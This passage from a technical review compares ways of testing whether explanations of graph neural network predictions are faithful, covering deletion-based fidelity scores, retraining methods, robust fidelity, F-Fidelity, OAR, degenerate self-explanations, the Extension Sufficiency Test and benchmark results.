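| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

$D$ was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in nine of them each ranking did best under its own operation. A benchmark that tests only by deletion can therefore favour explainers that work by deletion. In Synth-Dist, an artificial dataset where the label depends on the distance between two patterns, the suppression ranking did better on both tests. In BA-2Motifs, the overall result was inconclusive, and the estimate fell from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

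Using probabilities instead of raw scores gave the same totals of 10 and nine, but not for the same datasets. BA-2Motifs showed the effect, and SPMotif, another artificial dataset, no longer did. Each undirected edge carries messages in both directions, and the main experiment ranked the directions separately, so a test could remove one and leave the other. When Di Mauro and colleagues instead treated the two directions as one edge, all 11 combinations showed the pattern.

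The GIN controls are strong evidence that the effect comes from reweighting. The count of nine in 11 is less reliable as a general rate, because all three GATv2 combinations involve molecules, and because Di Mauro and colleagues added datasets and chose the raw score as the main output after a run that they discarded. However, Amara and colleagues had seen a related problem in 2023. On five of their six datasets, setting edge weights to zero instead of deleting the edges changed which three explainers had the best retention scores.

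GNNExplainer gave weaker results. In PyTorch Geometric, its mask acts on messages after normalisation, so running it there and then deleting the top edges mixes suppression with deletion. Di Mauro and colleagues kept these rankings and changed only the test. The scores clearly differed in seven of the 11 combinations, with five higher under suppression and two under deletion. When they added a structural version of the explainer, each ranking did best under its own operation in only four combinations.

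Those comparisons use unstable rankings. Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph from different random starting points, and the rankings were often only weakly correlated. In a separate pilot, even 1,600 rounds of optimisation, 16 times the number in the main experiment, did not reliably produce a settled ranking. A top-K set from a single run may therefore depend a good deal on its starting point.

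### From edges to nodes

Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges, and neither of their operations removes a node. The same reweighting happens when a node is deleted, because its edges are deleted too. In nitrobenzene, the carbon next to the nitro group has three neighbours. Deleting the nitrogen leaves two, and in a network that averages messages, each one's weight rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

The equivalence for GIN does not carry over to nodes, because a node also contributes to the readout. If we block every message to and from A in the chain, the score falls to 6, because the readout still includes A's own state of 2. If we delete A, the score falls to 4. When the readout is an average, deletion also changes the number of nodes it divides by. The choice of operation can therefore matter for node rankings even in a GIN, although how often it changes the order remains untested.

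The choice between deletion and suppression depends on the question. Deletion fits a question about the graph, such as what the model would predict if a bond were missing, while suppression fits a question about the calculation, such as how much the model uses the message that travels along the bond.

### When the altered graph is unlike the training data

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* points out that a classifier's low error on graphs like its training data implies nothing about its output for a fragment that never occurs alone. This is the out-of-distribution problem. For example, a nitro group has three atoms and two bonds, whereas molecules in the mutagenicity data have about 30 atoms. If the model stops predicting "mutagenic" when it receives only the nitro group, the group may be insufficient for that prediction, or the model's output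 may not be meaningful for such a small graph.

A retention test can underrate good explanations or overrate bad ones. Amara and colleagues plotted a classifier's internal representations of molecules and found that the explanations of a toxic molecule lay closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones. The model classified these fragments as non-toxic even though they were valid toxic fragments, so a retention test would have marked down good explanations. Fang, Liu and colleagues give an example of the opposite error in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*. A molecule is mutagenic because of an amino group, but the model still predicts "mutagenic" when given only a carbon and a chlorine, so that irrelevant pair looks sufficient on a retention test.

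Removing parts of a graph that shouldn't matter can reveal the problem. Amara and colleagues made artificial graphs in which small patterns, either houses or grids, determine the label against a random background. A model that used only the patterns and handled unfamiliar graphs well would have kept its accuracy when they removed the background edges first, but accuracy fell. A deletion test on these graphs would have rated the background as important even though it doesn't determine the label. Accuracy also fell on real molecules when they first removed edges outside the nitro and amino groups.

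### Retraining on the altered graphs

*GInX-Eval*, the method that Amara and colleagues propose, lets the model adapt to the missing edges before measuring how much they matter. It first ranks the edges of every training and test graph with the explainer under evaluation. Then it deletes the top 10% from all of them, fine-tunes the model on the altered training graphs, and measures accuracy on the altered test graphs. It repeats this at higher percentages, up to 90%. The score is

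$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy after removing the top share } t$$

so a high score means that the deleted edges carried information the model could not replace.

On the house-and-grid graphs, this worked as intended. When the pattern edges were removed first, accuracy fell sharply once 10% of edges were gone. When the order was random, it began to fall after 20%, and when the background edges were removed first, it did not fall. On the molecules, removing 90% of edges, starting with the nitro and amino groups, lowered accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. The 0.07 difference roughly indicates how much of the original drop came from unfamiliar graphs.

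Amara and colleagues then compared a dozen explainers with random edge scores on six datasets. Random deletion removed more informative edges than deletion guided by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out, PGExplainer (the method from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*) or RCExplainer. GNNExplainer and some others did about as well as random scores. In ordinary retention tests on the same data, the gradient-based methods had done better than GNNExplainer.

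Failing to beat random deletion is weak evidence against these widely used explainers, because the test barely separates a perfect ranking from a meaningless one. On all the datasets with known answers except Benzene, random deletion did about as much damage as deleting the correct edges. Amara and colleagues suggest this happens because losing just a few of the correct edges is enough to spoil a pattern. Likewise, losing any one atom of the five-atom molecule breaks the nitro group. Random deletions also spread across the graph, so they can break several patterns at once.

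A more basic objection is that the fine-tuned model is no longer the model being explained. Suppose a classifier relies on chlorines, although nitro groups would predict the label equally well. If an explainer correctly picks out the chlorines and the tester deletes them, fine-tuning teaches the model to use the nitro groups instead. Accuracy recovers, so the correct explanation scores poorly. Amara and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in the molecules, where the fine-tuned model still reached 85% accuracy after half the edges were removed at random, compared with about 91% originally.

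*GInX-Eval* replies that without fine-tuning, nobody can tell the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. It also presents its method as a tool for checking explainers and ground-truth labels rather than as a routine score, partly because repeated training takes a lot of computation. This is a fair defence if the aim is to find out which edges carry information about the label, but the objection still holds for claims about what one particular classifier relies on.

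A retrained model can also learn the label from the pattern of removals itself, as shown in earlier work cited by *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024). For example, an explainer might delete nitro groups from mutagenic molecules and ring carbons from harmless ones. The retrained model could then learn that a broken ring means "harmless", and its accuracy would stay high however important the deleted atoms were.

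### Removing only a little at a time

Robust fidelity, proposed in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, makes smaller changes to the graph without retraining the model. This avoids the objection to retraining and requires only query access to the model. The paper's experiments remove each edge of the explanation (for RFid+) or of the complement (for RFid-) with a probability of 0.1, and the score is the average drop in output over 50 random samples. At a probability of 1, the two scores become the ordinary Fid+ and Fid-. At 0, the graph never changes, so there is no distribution shift, but both scores are always zero.

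To test the scores, the paper made worse explanations from patterns known to determine the label, deleting up to 90% of each pattern's edges and adding up to 90% of the other edges. It measured each explanation's distance from the true pattern by counting the edges that differed. As this distance grows, Fid+ should fall and Fid- should rise, so their ideal rank correlations with distance are −1 and 1, respectively.

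| Dataset and model | Fid+ | RFid+ | Fid- | RFid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG molecules, GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs, GIN | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG molecules, GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Grid, GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The largest improvement was for the GCN on molecules, where the ordinary scores hardly tracked the quality of the explanation. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, a node-labelling task, all four scores put the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. The paper suggests that the GIN generalises poorly on this task.

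Because fidelity scores ignore the size of an explanation, the paper reports each of these correlations with the share of added edges held fixed. The table therefore shows that RFid detects missing pattern edges, but not that it detects superfluous ones. The comparison also assumes that the trained model relies on the pattern, which is likely for an accurate model on artificial graphs but less certain for real molecules.

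Gentle deletion also lowers the score. A nitro group has two bonds, so the chance that a sample deletes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The other 81% of samples leave the molecule unchanged, so even if losing either bond took the model's probability from 1 to 0, RFid+ would average only 0.19. The score can still be used to compare explanations of similar size, but a low value alone doesn't mean that the nitro group is unnecessary.

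Zheng and colleagues, some of whom also developed robust fidelity, raise two further problems. A fixed share of a large complement can still contain many edges, and a fragile model may give unreliable answers even after a small change. In an image classifier they tested, blanking a random 5% of the pixels cut accuracy from 73% to 57%, and blanking 10% cut it to 42%. These figures may not carry over to graphs, but Fang and colleagues argue that graphs are especially sensitive, because adding or deleting even one edge can break a basic rule such as how many bonds an atom may have.

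### Preparing a copy of the model for missing parts

*F-Fidelity* combines fine-tuning with partial removal. It makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on inputs from which it has removed random parts, up to a share $\beta$, usually 10%. The removals don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak its choices, and one copy can serve to test every explainer. During the test, the method removes random parts of the explanation or the complement, as RFid does, but never more than the share the copy has learned to handle. For an explanation of $s$ parts in an input of $n$, the share it removes is

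$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share the tester would otherwise remove, by default one half. If we applied this to the nodes of a 30-atom molecule, the limit would be three atoms. The test would remove three atoms at a time from a top-10 set, instead of five, and two from a top-4 set.

With 10% of the pixels blanked, the fine-tuned copy of the image classifier had an accuracy of 73%, compared with 42% for the original. To check whether fine-tuning also led to better scores, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an explainer's output, so that they knew which versions should rank lower. For Grad-CAM on the same classifier, the ideal correlation between the deletion score and the correct order was −1. *F-Fidelity* reached −0.60, while ordinary Fid+ reached 0.81 and robust fidelity 0.20, both in the wrong direction.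 ROAR, the image method whose retraining idea *GInX-Eval* adapted to graphs, reached 0.99, which means it almost exactly reversed the correct order.

The advantage was smaller on other datasets. On a second image dataset, robust fidelity and *F-Fidelity* both reached −1.00 on this measure. On text, where models lost little accuracy when words were missing, even ordinary fidelity was nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first masking 5% or 10% of the input at random, and using the simpler scores if accuracy drops little.

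None of these experiments used graphs. *RAW-Explainer* uses a separate graph network, trained with random edge deletion, to evaluate explanations of missing links in knowledge graphs, which store facts as connections between entities. According to the paper, uniform deletion can be too broad there because the relevant edges usually lie close to the entities in question. It could also be too broad for a molecule in which one small group of atoms determines the label.

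The objection about testing a different model also applies here, but less strongly than to *GInX-Eval*, because the fine-tuning is lighter and doesn't target the edges under test. Zheng and colleagues reply that random masking smooths the model's response to small changes while keeping its overall decisions. On intact images, the original model and the fine-tuned copy had almost the same accuracy, 73.2% and 73.1%, and Grad-CAM highlighted similar areas in both. But the two models' predictions agreed less as $\beta$ rose, so Zheng and colleagues recommend a moderate value such as 10%.

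This reply is only partly convincing. Two models can have equal accuracy and still rely on different features, and comparing their heat maps by eye depends on the kind of explainer that the method is supposed to judge. Fine-tuning also changed the copies more in some other experiments, lowering one image model's accuracy on intact inputs from 50% to 47% and raising a fault detector's from 82% to 86%. A good *F-Fidelity* score is therefore evidence about the original model only to the extent that the fine-tuned copy behaves like it on the inputs being explained.

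### Giving typical graphs more weight

Fang and colleagues also keep the original model, but they count its answers on strange graphs less. Their method, OAR (short for OOD-resistant adversarial robustness), holds the explanation fixed and makes many random changes to the complement, adding edges as well as deleting them. It runs the classifier on each altered graph $G'_k$ and compares a weighted average of the outputs with the original:

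$$\delta = \sum_k w_k f(G'_k) - f(G), \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{L(G'_k)}$$

The closer $\delta$ is to zero, the better the explanation. The weights come from a variational graph autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the graphs in the dataset and rebuild their edges. $L$ is its reconstruction error, which tends to be high for graphs unlike those in the dataset.

Suppose the original probability is 0.95, and two altered graphs get 0.9 and 0.3. Their plain average is 0.6, which is 0.35 below the original and suggests a poor explanation. If the reconstruction error is 1 for the first graph and 5 for the second, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The weighted average is then 0.8, which is 0.15 below the original.

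A simplified version, SimOAR, omits the second network. It limits the changes to a small share of the edges and takes a plain average. On the Mutagenicity molecules, it took 0.96 milliseconds per graph, compared with 1.78 for OAR and 0.13 for ordinary removal.

Fang and colleagues used each method to rank six explainers, and compared each ranking with one based on recall, the share of the known correct edges that an explainer found. The table converts their correlations into the number of pairs of explainers, out of 15, that each method put in the same order as recall. Random guessing would match recall on about half of the pairs.

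| Dataset | Ordinary removal | Generated complement | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (artificial) | 11 | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| TR3 (artificial) | 10 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| MNIST-sp (digits) | 5 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Mutagenicity | 11 | 10 | 15 | 12 |

The second column is for a method that uses a generative model to fill in a realistic complement around the explanation. Fang and colleagues describe how this can fail. They report that in the Mutagenicity data, molecules with a chlorine always have an amino group as well. Given only the chlorine, the generative model tends to add an amino group, the classifier predicts "mutagenic", and the prediction is attributed to the chlorine.

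OAR's lead is large, but this experiment scores tests by how well they agree with recall, which measures plausibility. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the known answers may not match how the model decides. If a classifier had learned a shortcut, an accurate test of faithfulness should disagree with recall, and it would score lower here as a result.

Another objection is that OAR moves the problem of trust from one opaque network to another. Fang and colleagues reply that SimOAR uses only simple, visible rules and still did better than the older methods on all four datasets, so they recommend it over full OAR. SimOAR is close to RFid-, since both keep the explanation, make a few random changes elsewhere, and test only sufficiency.

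Making few changes keeps the graph similar to the training data but makes the test easier to pass. In the earlier molecule with 18 irrelevant atoms, the set {d, e, a} passed 90% of the time when the test deleted one atom outside the set, and failed when it deleted all of them. But the stricter test runs the model on a three-atom graph, which may be unlike any graph in its training data.

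## Can a model display a top-K set unrelated to its decision?

The explanations so far have mostly come from an explainer applied to a finished classifier. A self-explainable GNN instead produces its own explanation each time it makes a prediction. It has two parts that train together. A selector $e$ scores the nodes or edges and picks a subgraph $R$, for example the top K, and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from that subgraph:

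$$R = e(G), \qquad f(G) = g(R)$$

A model can display nodes that have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, even when the classifier receives only those nodes and the explanation seems faithful by construction. This is possible because the selector reads the whole graph, and its choice can carry information about the nodes it leaves out.

### A comparison with random subgraphs

Doubts about these models began when *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the models' explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. The paper tested GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN on two molecular datasets and two artificial ones, leaving out two cases in which ProtGNN had failed to learn the task. Random subgraphs did at least as well as the explanations in seven of the remaining 14 model-dataset combinations on the deletion test,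 and in three on the retention test.

In the most extreme case, a version of PIGNN labelled every graph correctly, but deleting its explanation changed the result for only 1% of graphs, while deleting a random subgraph changed it for 50%.

Only GISST has a selector of the kind described above. ProtGNN and PIGNN compare the graph with learned examples and then translate the match back into nodes and edges. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that this inexact translation could explain the two models' poor scores, so those scores are weaker evidence about models that select a subgraph first.

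### Leaks into the classifier

In practice, the classifier often receives more than the selected subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues, in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, list four conditions that keep outside information away from it:

- The classifier starts from the raw node features. The selector's own node states already contain information from neighbouring nodes.
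- Discarded parts of the graph have a weight of exactly zero, since even a weight of 0.05 lets messages through.
- The readout pools only the selected nodes.
- Messages travel only between neighbours. Some networks add a virtual node with links to all the others, which carries information across the whole graph.

None of the models they examined reliably met all four. GSAT and GISST, for example, give discarded edges low weights instead of zero and pool every node in the graph. Azzolin and colleagues added the missing conditions and measured faithfulness with their combined score for sufficiency and necessity, where 100 is perfect. The results varied widely:

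| Change | Model and dataset | Faithfulness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool selected nodes | GSAT, blood–brain barrier molecules | 27 → 33 | 79 → 80 |
| Pool selected nodes | LECI, coloured digits | 48 → 58 | 26 → 58 |
| Exact zeros | RAGE, blood–brain barrier molecules | 33 → 46 | 82 → 84 |
| Exact zeros | GSAT, artificial graphs (BaMS) | 35 → 21 | 100 → 98 |
| Raw features | CIGA, artificial graphs (Motif2) | 38 → 49 | 46 → 53 |
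| Raw features | CIGA, assay molecules | 33 → 3 | 69 → 49 |

Changing the readout helped most consistently, raising faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons, not counting the two datasets that seem to require information from the whole graph. Exact zeros helped RAGE but damaged GSAT, probably because they are hard to train with.

Even a perfectly sealed classifier would not be enough, because the selector must also keep choosing the same subgraph when the complement changes.

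### A green node and a violet node

A model can even encode its entire decision in its choice of subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues construct such a model in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*. Every graph in their artificial dataset, RBGV, contains red and blue nodes with random links between them, plus one green node and one violet node with no edges. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise.

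The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then displays the green node if there are at least as many red as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier has learned to predict 0 from green and 1 from violet. For a graph with three red and two blue nodes, the selector displays green and the classifier correctly predicts 0.

The model classifies every graph correctly, and its classifier can meet all four conditions above. But the green node is present in every graph, so its presence doesn't indicate the correct label. The selector has already determined the label from the red and blue nodes, which the explanation omits. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate because they encode the label without showing how the model inferred it.

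If we swap green and violet in both the selector and the classifier, we get a model with identical predictions and the opposite explanations. Yet someone looking at many of the original model's explanations would conclude that green nodes cause label 0.

### Why training doesn't rule this out

Self-explainable models usually train with a penalty that keeps explanations small. SMGNN, one such model, minimises roughly

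$$\text{classification loss} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|V|}\sum_u p_u + \frac{\lambda_2}{|V|}\sum_u H(p_u)$$

where $p_u$ is the score of node $u$, $|V|$ is the number of nodes, and $H$ is an entropy term that pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The graph with three red and two blue nodes has seven nodes in total. Displaying only the green one costs $\lambda_1/7$, because the other two terms are zero. No selection with at least one node costs less.

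By comparison, a set that guarantees label 0 whichever other nodes are removed must contain at least two red nodes, to match the two blue ones. The smallest such set has a size penalty of $2\lambda_1/7$, so the penalty favours the green node over a sufficient explanation. A single red node has the same penalty as the green one, but it would also fail to show that the model counts.

Azzolin and colleagues prove this in general. Let $\phi(G)$ be the correct label of graph $G$, and suppose that every graph contains the same set of anchor nodes, one node $z_y$ for each label $y$. Then the model with

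$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

achieves the lowest possible expected loss, penalties included, for five designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The proof assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the selection is never empty, and that the selector gives each node either the maximum score or a fixed low value.

GSAT penalises scores that depart from a default value such as 0.7, so the selection with the lowest loss again has one node with a score of 1. CAL has no penalty on size, so any selection from which the classifier can determine the label can reach a loss of zero.

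Few real datasets contain a green and a violet node, but many have something similar, such as background in images or punctuation in text. Brain graphs come close because every scan contains the same regions. An extended version of the theorem does not require the same nodes to appear in every graph. The selector can use different small subgraphs in different graphs, as long as each graph contains one assigned to its label and no subgraph is assigned to two labels. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, displaying them gives a loss no higher than displaying the true explanation would.

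The theorem shows that degenerate explanations can be optimal, but not that training will produce them. It also doesn't cover designs such as DIR, which always keeps a fixed share of the graph.

### Models trained to display uninformative nodes

To see whether real networks can behave this way, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN to display uninformative nodes chosen in advance while still predicting the correct label. They used four datasets:

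- RBGV, where the models had to display the green or violet node.
- MNISTsp, a set of handwritten digits in which each node is a patch of the image. The models had to display patches of background.
- The Mutagenicity molecules, where they had to display carbon atoms for one label and hydrogen atoms for the other.
- SST2P, a set of short texts labelled as positive or negative. Each text has one comma and one full stop, added as unconnected nodes, and the models had to display one of these.

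Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points compared with ordinary training, and sometimes rose. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the displayed nodes matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of at least 92%. The exception was SMGNN on the texts, which scored 59% on test texts that differed from the training data and 96.5% on texts closer to that data.

A model can also display the explanation people would expect while using other features to decide. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corner patches of each digit image according to the digit, to stand in for a protected attribute such as race or sex. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to display only the digit and its immediate surroundings. Both models were almost perfectly accurate, and their explanations matched what a person would choose, so an auditor who judged them by plausibility would have approved them. But swapping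 the colours for those of other digits reduced accuracy to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN.

### Why ordinary tests miss the green node

We can run the tests from earlier sections on the graph with three red and two blue nodes, with the green node as its explanation:

- The retention test (Fid-) keeps only the green node. The graph now has zero red and zero blue nodes, and because zero is at least zero, the selector displays green again. The prediction doesn't change, so the explanation passes. A violet explanation would fail, since this graph also gets label 0.
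- Robust fidelity (RFid-) deletes random edges outside the explanation. The model only counts nodes, so nothing changes.
- A third test replaces the complement with that of another graph with the same label. Red nodes are again at least as numerous as blue ones, so the prediction stays the same.
- The deletion test (Fid+) removes the green node. The selector has nothing to display, and the classifier's output becomes an uncertain 0.5. By this test, the green node is necessary.

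The last result is correct about the classifier, which does depend on the green node. Necessity tests are therefore unsuitable for finding this kind of failure. Requiring an explanation to pass both Fid- and Fid+ doesn't help either, since the green node passes both.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues propose a test that considers every graph between the explanation and the full input. For an explanation $R$ of graph $G$, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) is

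$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures the change in output. Fid- checks only the smallest of these graphs, $R$ itself, and RFid- checks only those that keep all the nodes. EST can remove any combination of nodes and edges outside the explanation. In the example, removing two red nodes leaves one red and two blue. The selector switches to violet, the label changes, and EST rejects the green node.

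EST also takes the largest change instead of the average, so a deletion that matters isn't averaged out by many harmless ones. The formula uses only the model's output, so we can apply it to any top-K set. In the five-atom molecule, EST accepts the nitro group, which keeps the score above the threshold of 5.5 whichever other atoms are removed. It rejects {d, e, a} because removing b or c lowers the score to 5.

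If EST could check every graph, it would accept a set only if no deletion outside the set changed the label. Searching for the smallest set that keeps the label on its own is less strict and would accept the green node.

There are usually too many graphs to check them all, so EST samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, does the same for each remaining edge, runs the model on the result, and repeats this a fixed number of times.

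Azzolin and colleagues compared EST with existing tests on the models trained to display uninformative nodes. Most tests had 50 attempts per graph, and a sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any attempt changed the label or made the model highly uncertain. They also trained models to display everything relevant, such as the whole digit, to check that the tests accept sufficient explanations. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each test rejected, as a range over GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. The ideal is 100 for the uninformative explanations and 0 for the sufficient ones.

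| Test | RBGV, uninformative | MNISTsp, uninformative | Mutagenicity, uninformative | SST2P, uninformative | RBGV, sufficient | MNISTsp, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1 | 1–22 |
| RFid- | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–1 | 1–15 |
| Replaced complement | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 76–93 | 35–86 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | – | – |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1 | 1–7 |

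Every existing test in the table missed most of the uninformative explanations on at least one dataset. On RBGV, the test that replaces the complement accepted almost all the explanations made of green and violet nodes, for the reason given above, and rejected most of the sufficient ones. For example, all the red nodes in a graph with a red majority form a sufficient explanation, but a new complement from a larger graph can contain enough blue nodes to outnumber them. Because this test also rejects many good explanations, its 99% on the molecules is weak evidence that it recognises bad ones.

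EST did well on both kinds of explanation but missed about half of the degenerate ones on RBGV and SST2P. On RBGV, sampling probably explains much of this. In a graph with three red and two blue nodes, a random draw leaves more blue than red 19% of the time, so 50 draws will almost certainly include such a case. With 60 red and 40 blue nodes, the chance is 1.8% per draw, or 59% over 50 draws. With 70 red and 30 blue, the chance over 50 draws is less than 0.1%. More draws help. For GSAT on RBGV, the share that EST rejected rose to about 65% with a larger budget, while the other tests levelled off at around 17% or below.

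EST can also reject good explanations, because some of the graphs it creates may be out of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation. This makes sense for an audit, but a rejection doesn't prove that an explanation is degenerate.

EST can't detect padding either. If we add 18 irrelevant atoms to the nitro group, the larger set still passes.

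### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs in the usual way, with settings that favoured small explanations. The last column of the table describes explanations from individual training runs, and the other figures are averages over several runs.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by Fid- (%) | Typical explanation |
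|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | one red or one blue node |
| RBGV, DIR (K = 1%) | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | violet node for label 0, a blue node for label 1 |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | green and violet nodes for label 0, nothing for label 1 |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | the digit and some background |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | background |
| Mutagenicity, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | scattered common atoms |
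| Mutagenicity, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | scattered common atoms |
| SST2P, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole text |
| SST2P, DIR (K = 10%) | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | punctuation and stop words |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | emotional words |

The DIR results are the most relevant to top-K sets, because DIR keeps a fixed share K of the nodes while it trains. On RBGV, reducing K from 50% to 1% left about one node, which can't show a majority, but accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 98.0%. In the run described in the table, every explanation passed the retention test. If K is small during training, the selector can learn to encode the label in whatever nodes fit, whereas a small K only shortens the list when an explainer ranks the nodes of a finished model. The selector doesn't always learn to do this successfully. On the molecules, a very small K reduced DIR's accuracy to 53.5%.

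Other models did well. GSAT found the digits in MNISTsp, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations, even though the theorem covers GSAT. SMGNN picked out emotional words in the texts, and every test Azzolin and colleagues ran accepted nearly all of its explanations. GSAT's perfect result on the same texts is much weaker evidence, because it gave every word a score close to 1 and so displayed them all.

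These experiments establish that degenerate explanations can arise unintentionally, but they don't establish how often. Azzolin and colleagues put uninformative nodes in RBGV and SST2P, and the settings favoured small explanations. On MNISTsp and the molecules, SMGNN's scores were sometimes all close to zero, and Azzolin and colleagues rescaled them before selecting nodes. Some of the background patches may therefore have been selected because of tiny differences in score. Nobody knows the correct explanation for the molecules, so some of the rejections could be wrong.

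### Explanations with too much in them

A weaker size penalty makes degenerate explanations less attractive, but it also makes explanations less consistent. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) investigated why the same model gives different explanations when retrained from a different random start. They traced this to weak limits on size, which leave room for irrelevant edges that vary from run to run. Combining the explanations of several models reduces the inconsistency, but the irrelevant edges are hard to eliminate completely.

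Increasing the penalty can also lower accuracy. In an experiment with SMGNN on artificial graphs, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports accuracy of 95–97% with weak penalties, about 93% at a strength of 0.5, and 81% at a strength of 1. Under the strongest penalties, even the scores of the edges that determine the label became unstable.

Feeding an explanation back into the model that produced it is one way to find the irrelevant edges. If the selector picks the same subgraph again, the explanation is self-consistent. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that most of the changes on the second pass affect unimportant parts of the graph, so they fine-tuned the model to make the two passes agree.

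*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* lowers an edge's score if that score changes between passes, without changing the trained model. This improved plausibility, measured by agreement with the known answers, in all 16 combinations of model and dataset in its main experiment, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It takes 4–6% more computation, whereas combining five separately trained models takes about 400% more.

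Self-consistency guarantees a perfect retention result. If $e(R) = R$, the classifier receives the same subgraph both times, so $f(R) = g(R) = f(G)$. But the green node also meets this condition. When the selector receives the green node alone, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes and displays it again.

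## How do explainers perform in benchmarks?

Benchmarks run many explainers on the same models and rank them by a common score, but their rankings often disagree. Saliency, which scores a node by the size of its gradient, was among the best at finding the right atoms in one molecular benchmark from 2025 and did worse than random guessing in another. The results depend heavily on how a benchmark judges explanations. It can compare an explanation with a random ordering, a known answer or a second run of the same explainer, or it can check whether the explanation helps a new model on unfamiliar data. Only the comparison with random orderings tests faithfulness directly, because it depends solely on the model's behaviour.

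### Random orderings

*Measuring What Matters*, published in July 2026, compared eight explainers on about two million explanations. Its measure of faithfulness, called pertinence, deletes edges in the explainer's order and checks after each deletion whether the output has fallen further than after the same number of random deletions. Let $m$ be the number of deletions it takes to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100. Then

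$$p = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big[\, C_{\text{del}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k) \,\big]$$

where $C_{\text{del}}(k)$ is the output after $k$ deletions in the explainer's order and $C_{\text{rand}}(k)$ is the output after $k$ deletions in a random order. The final score is an average over 30 to 100 random orders. To test a ranking of features, the benchmark replaces their values with those of a typical example that has a different prediction.

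Six of the eight explainers trace the output back to the input. They are saliency; Integrated Gradients; Input×Gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the feature value; Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, which discard negative signals on the way back; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the output layer by layer. GNNExplainer and GraphMask learn masks instead. The ranges below cover classification and regression tasks, for both nodes and edges.

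| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Stability, edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.77–0.94 | 0.84–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.78–0.94 | 0.83–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.57–0.63 | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deconvolution | 0.56–0.63 | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.55–0.87 | 0.58–0.75 | 1.00 |
| Saliency | 0.51–0.61 | 0.57–0.68 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.60–0.90 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.96–0.99 |
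| GraphMask | 0.31–0.61 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.80–0.89 |

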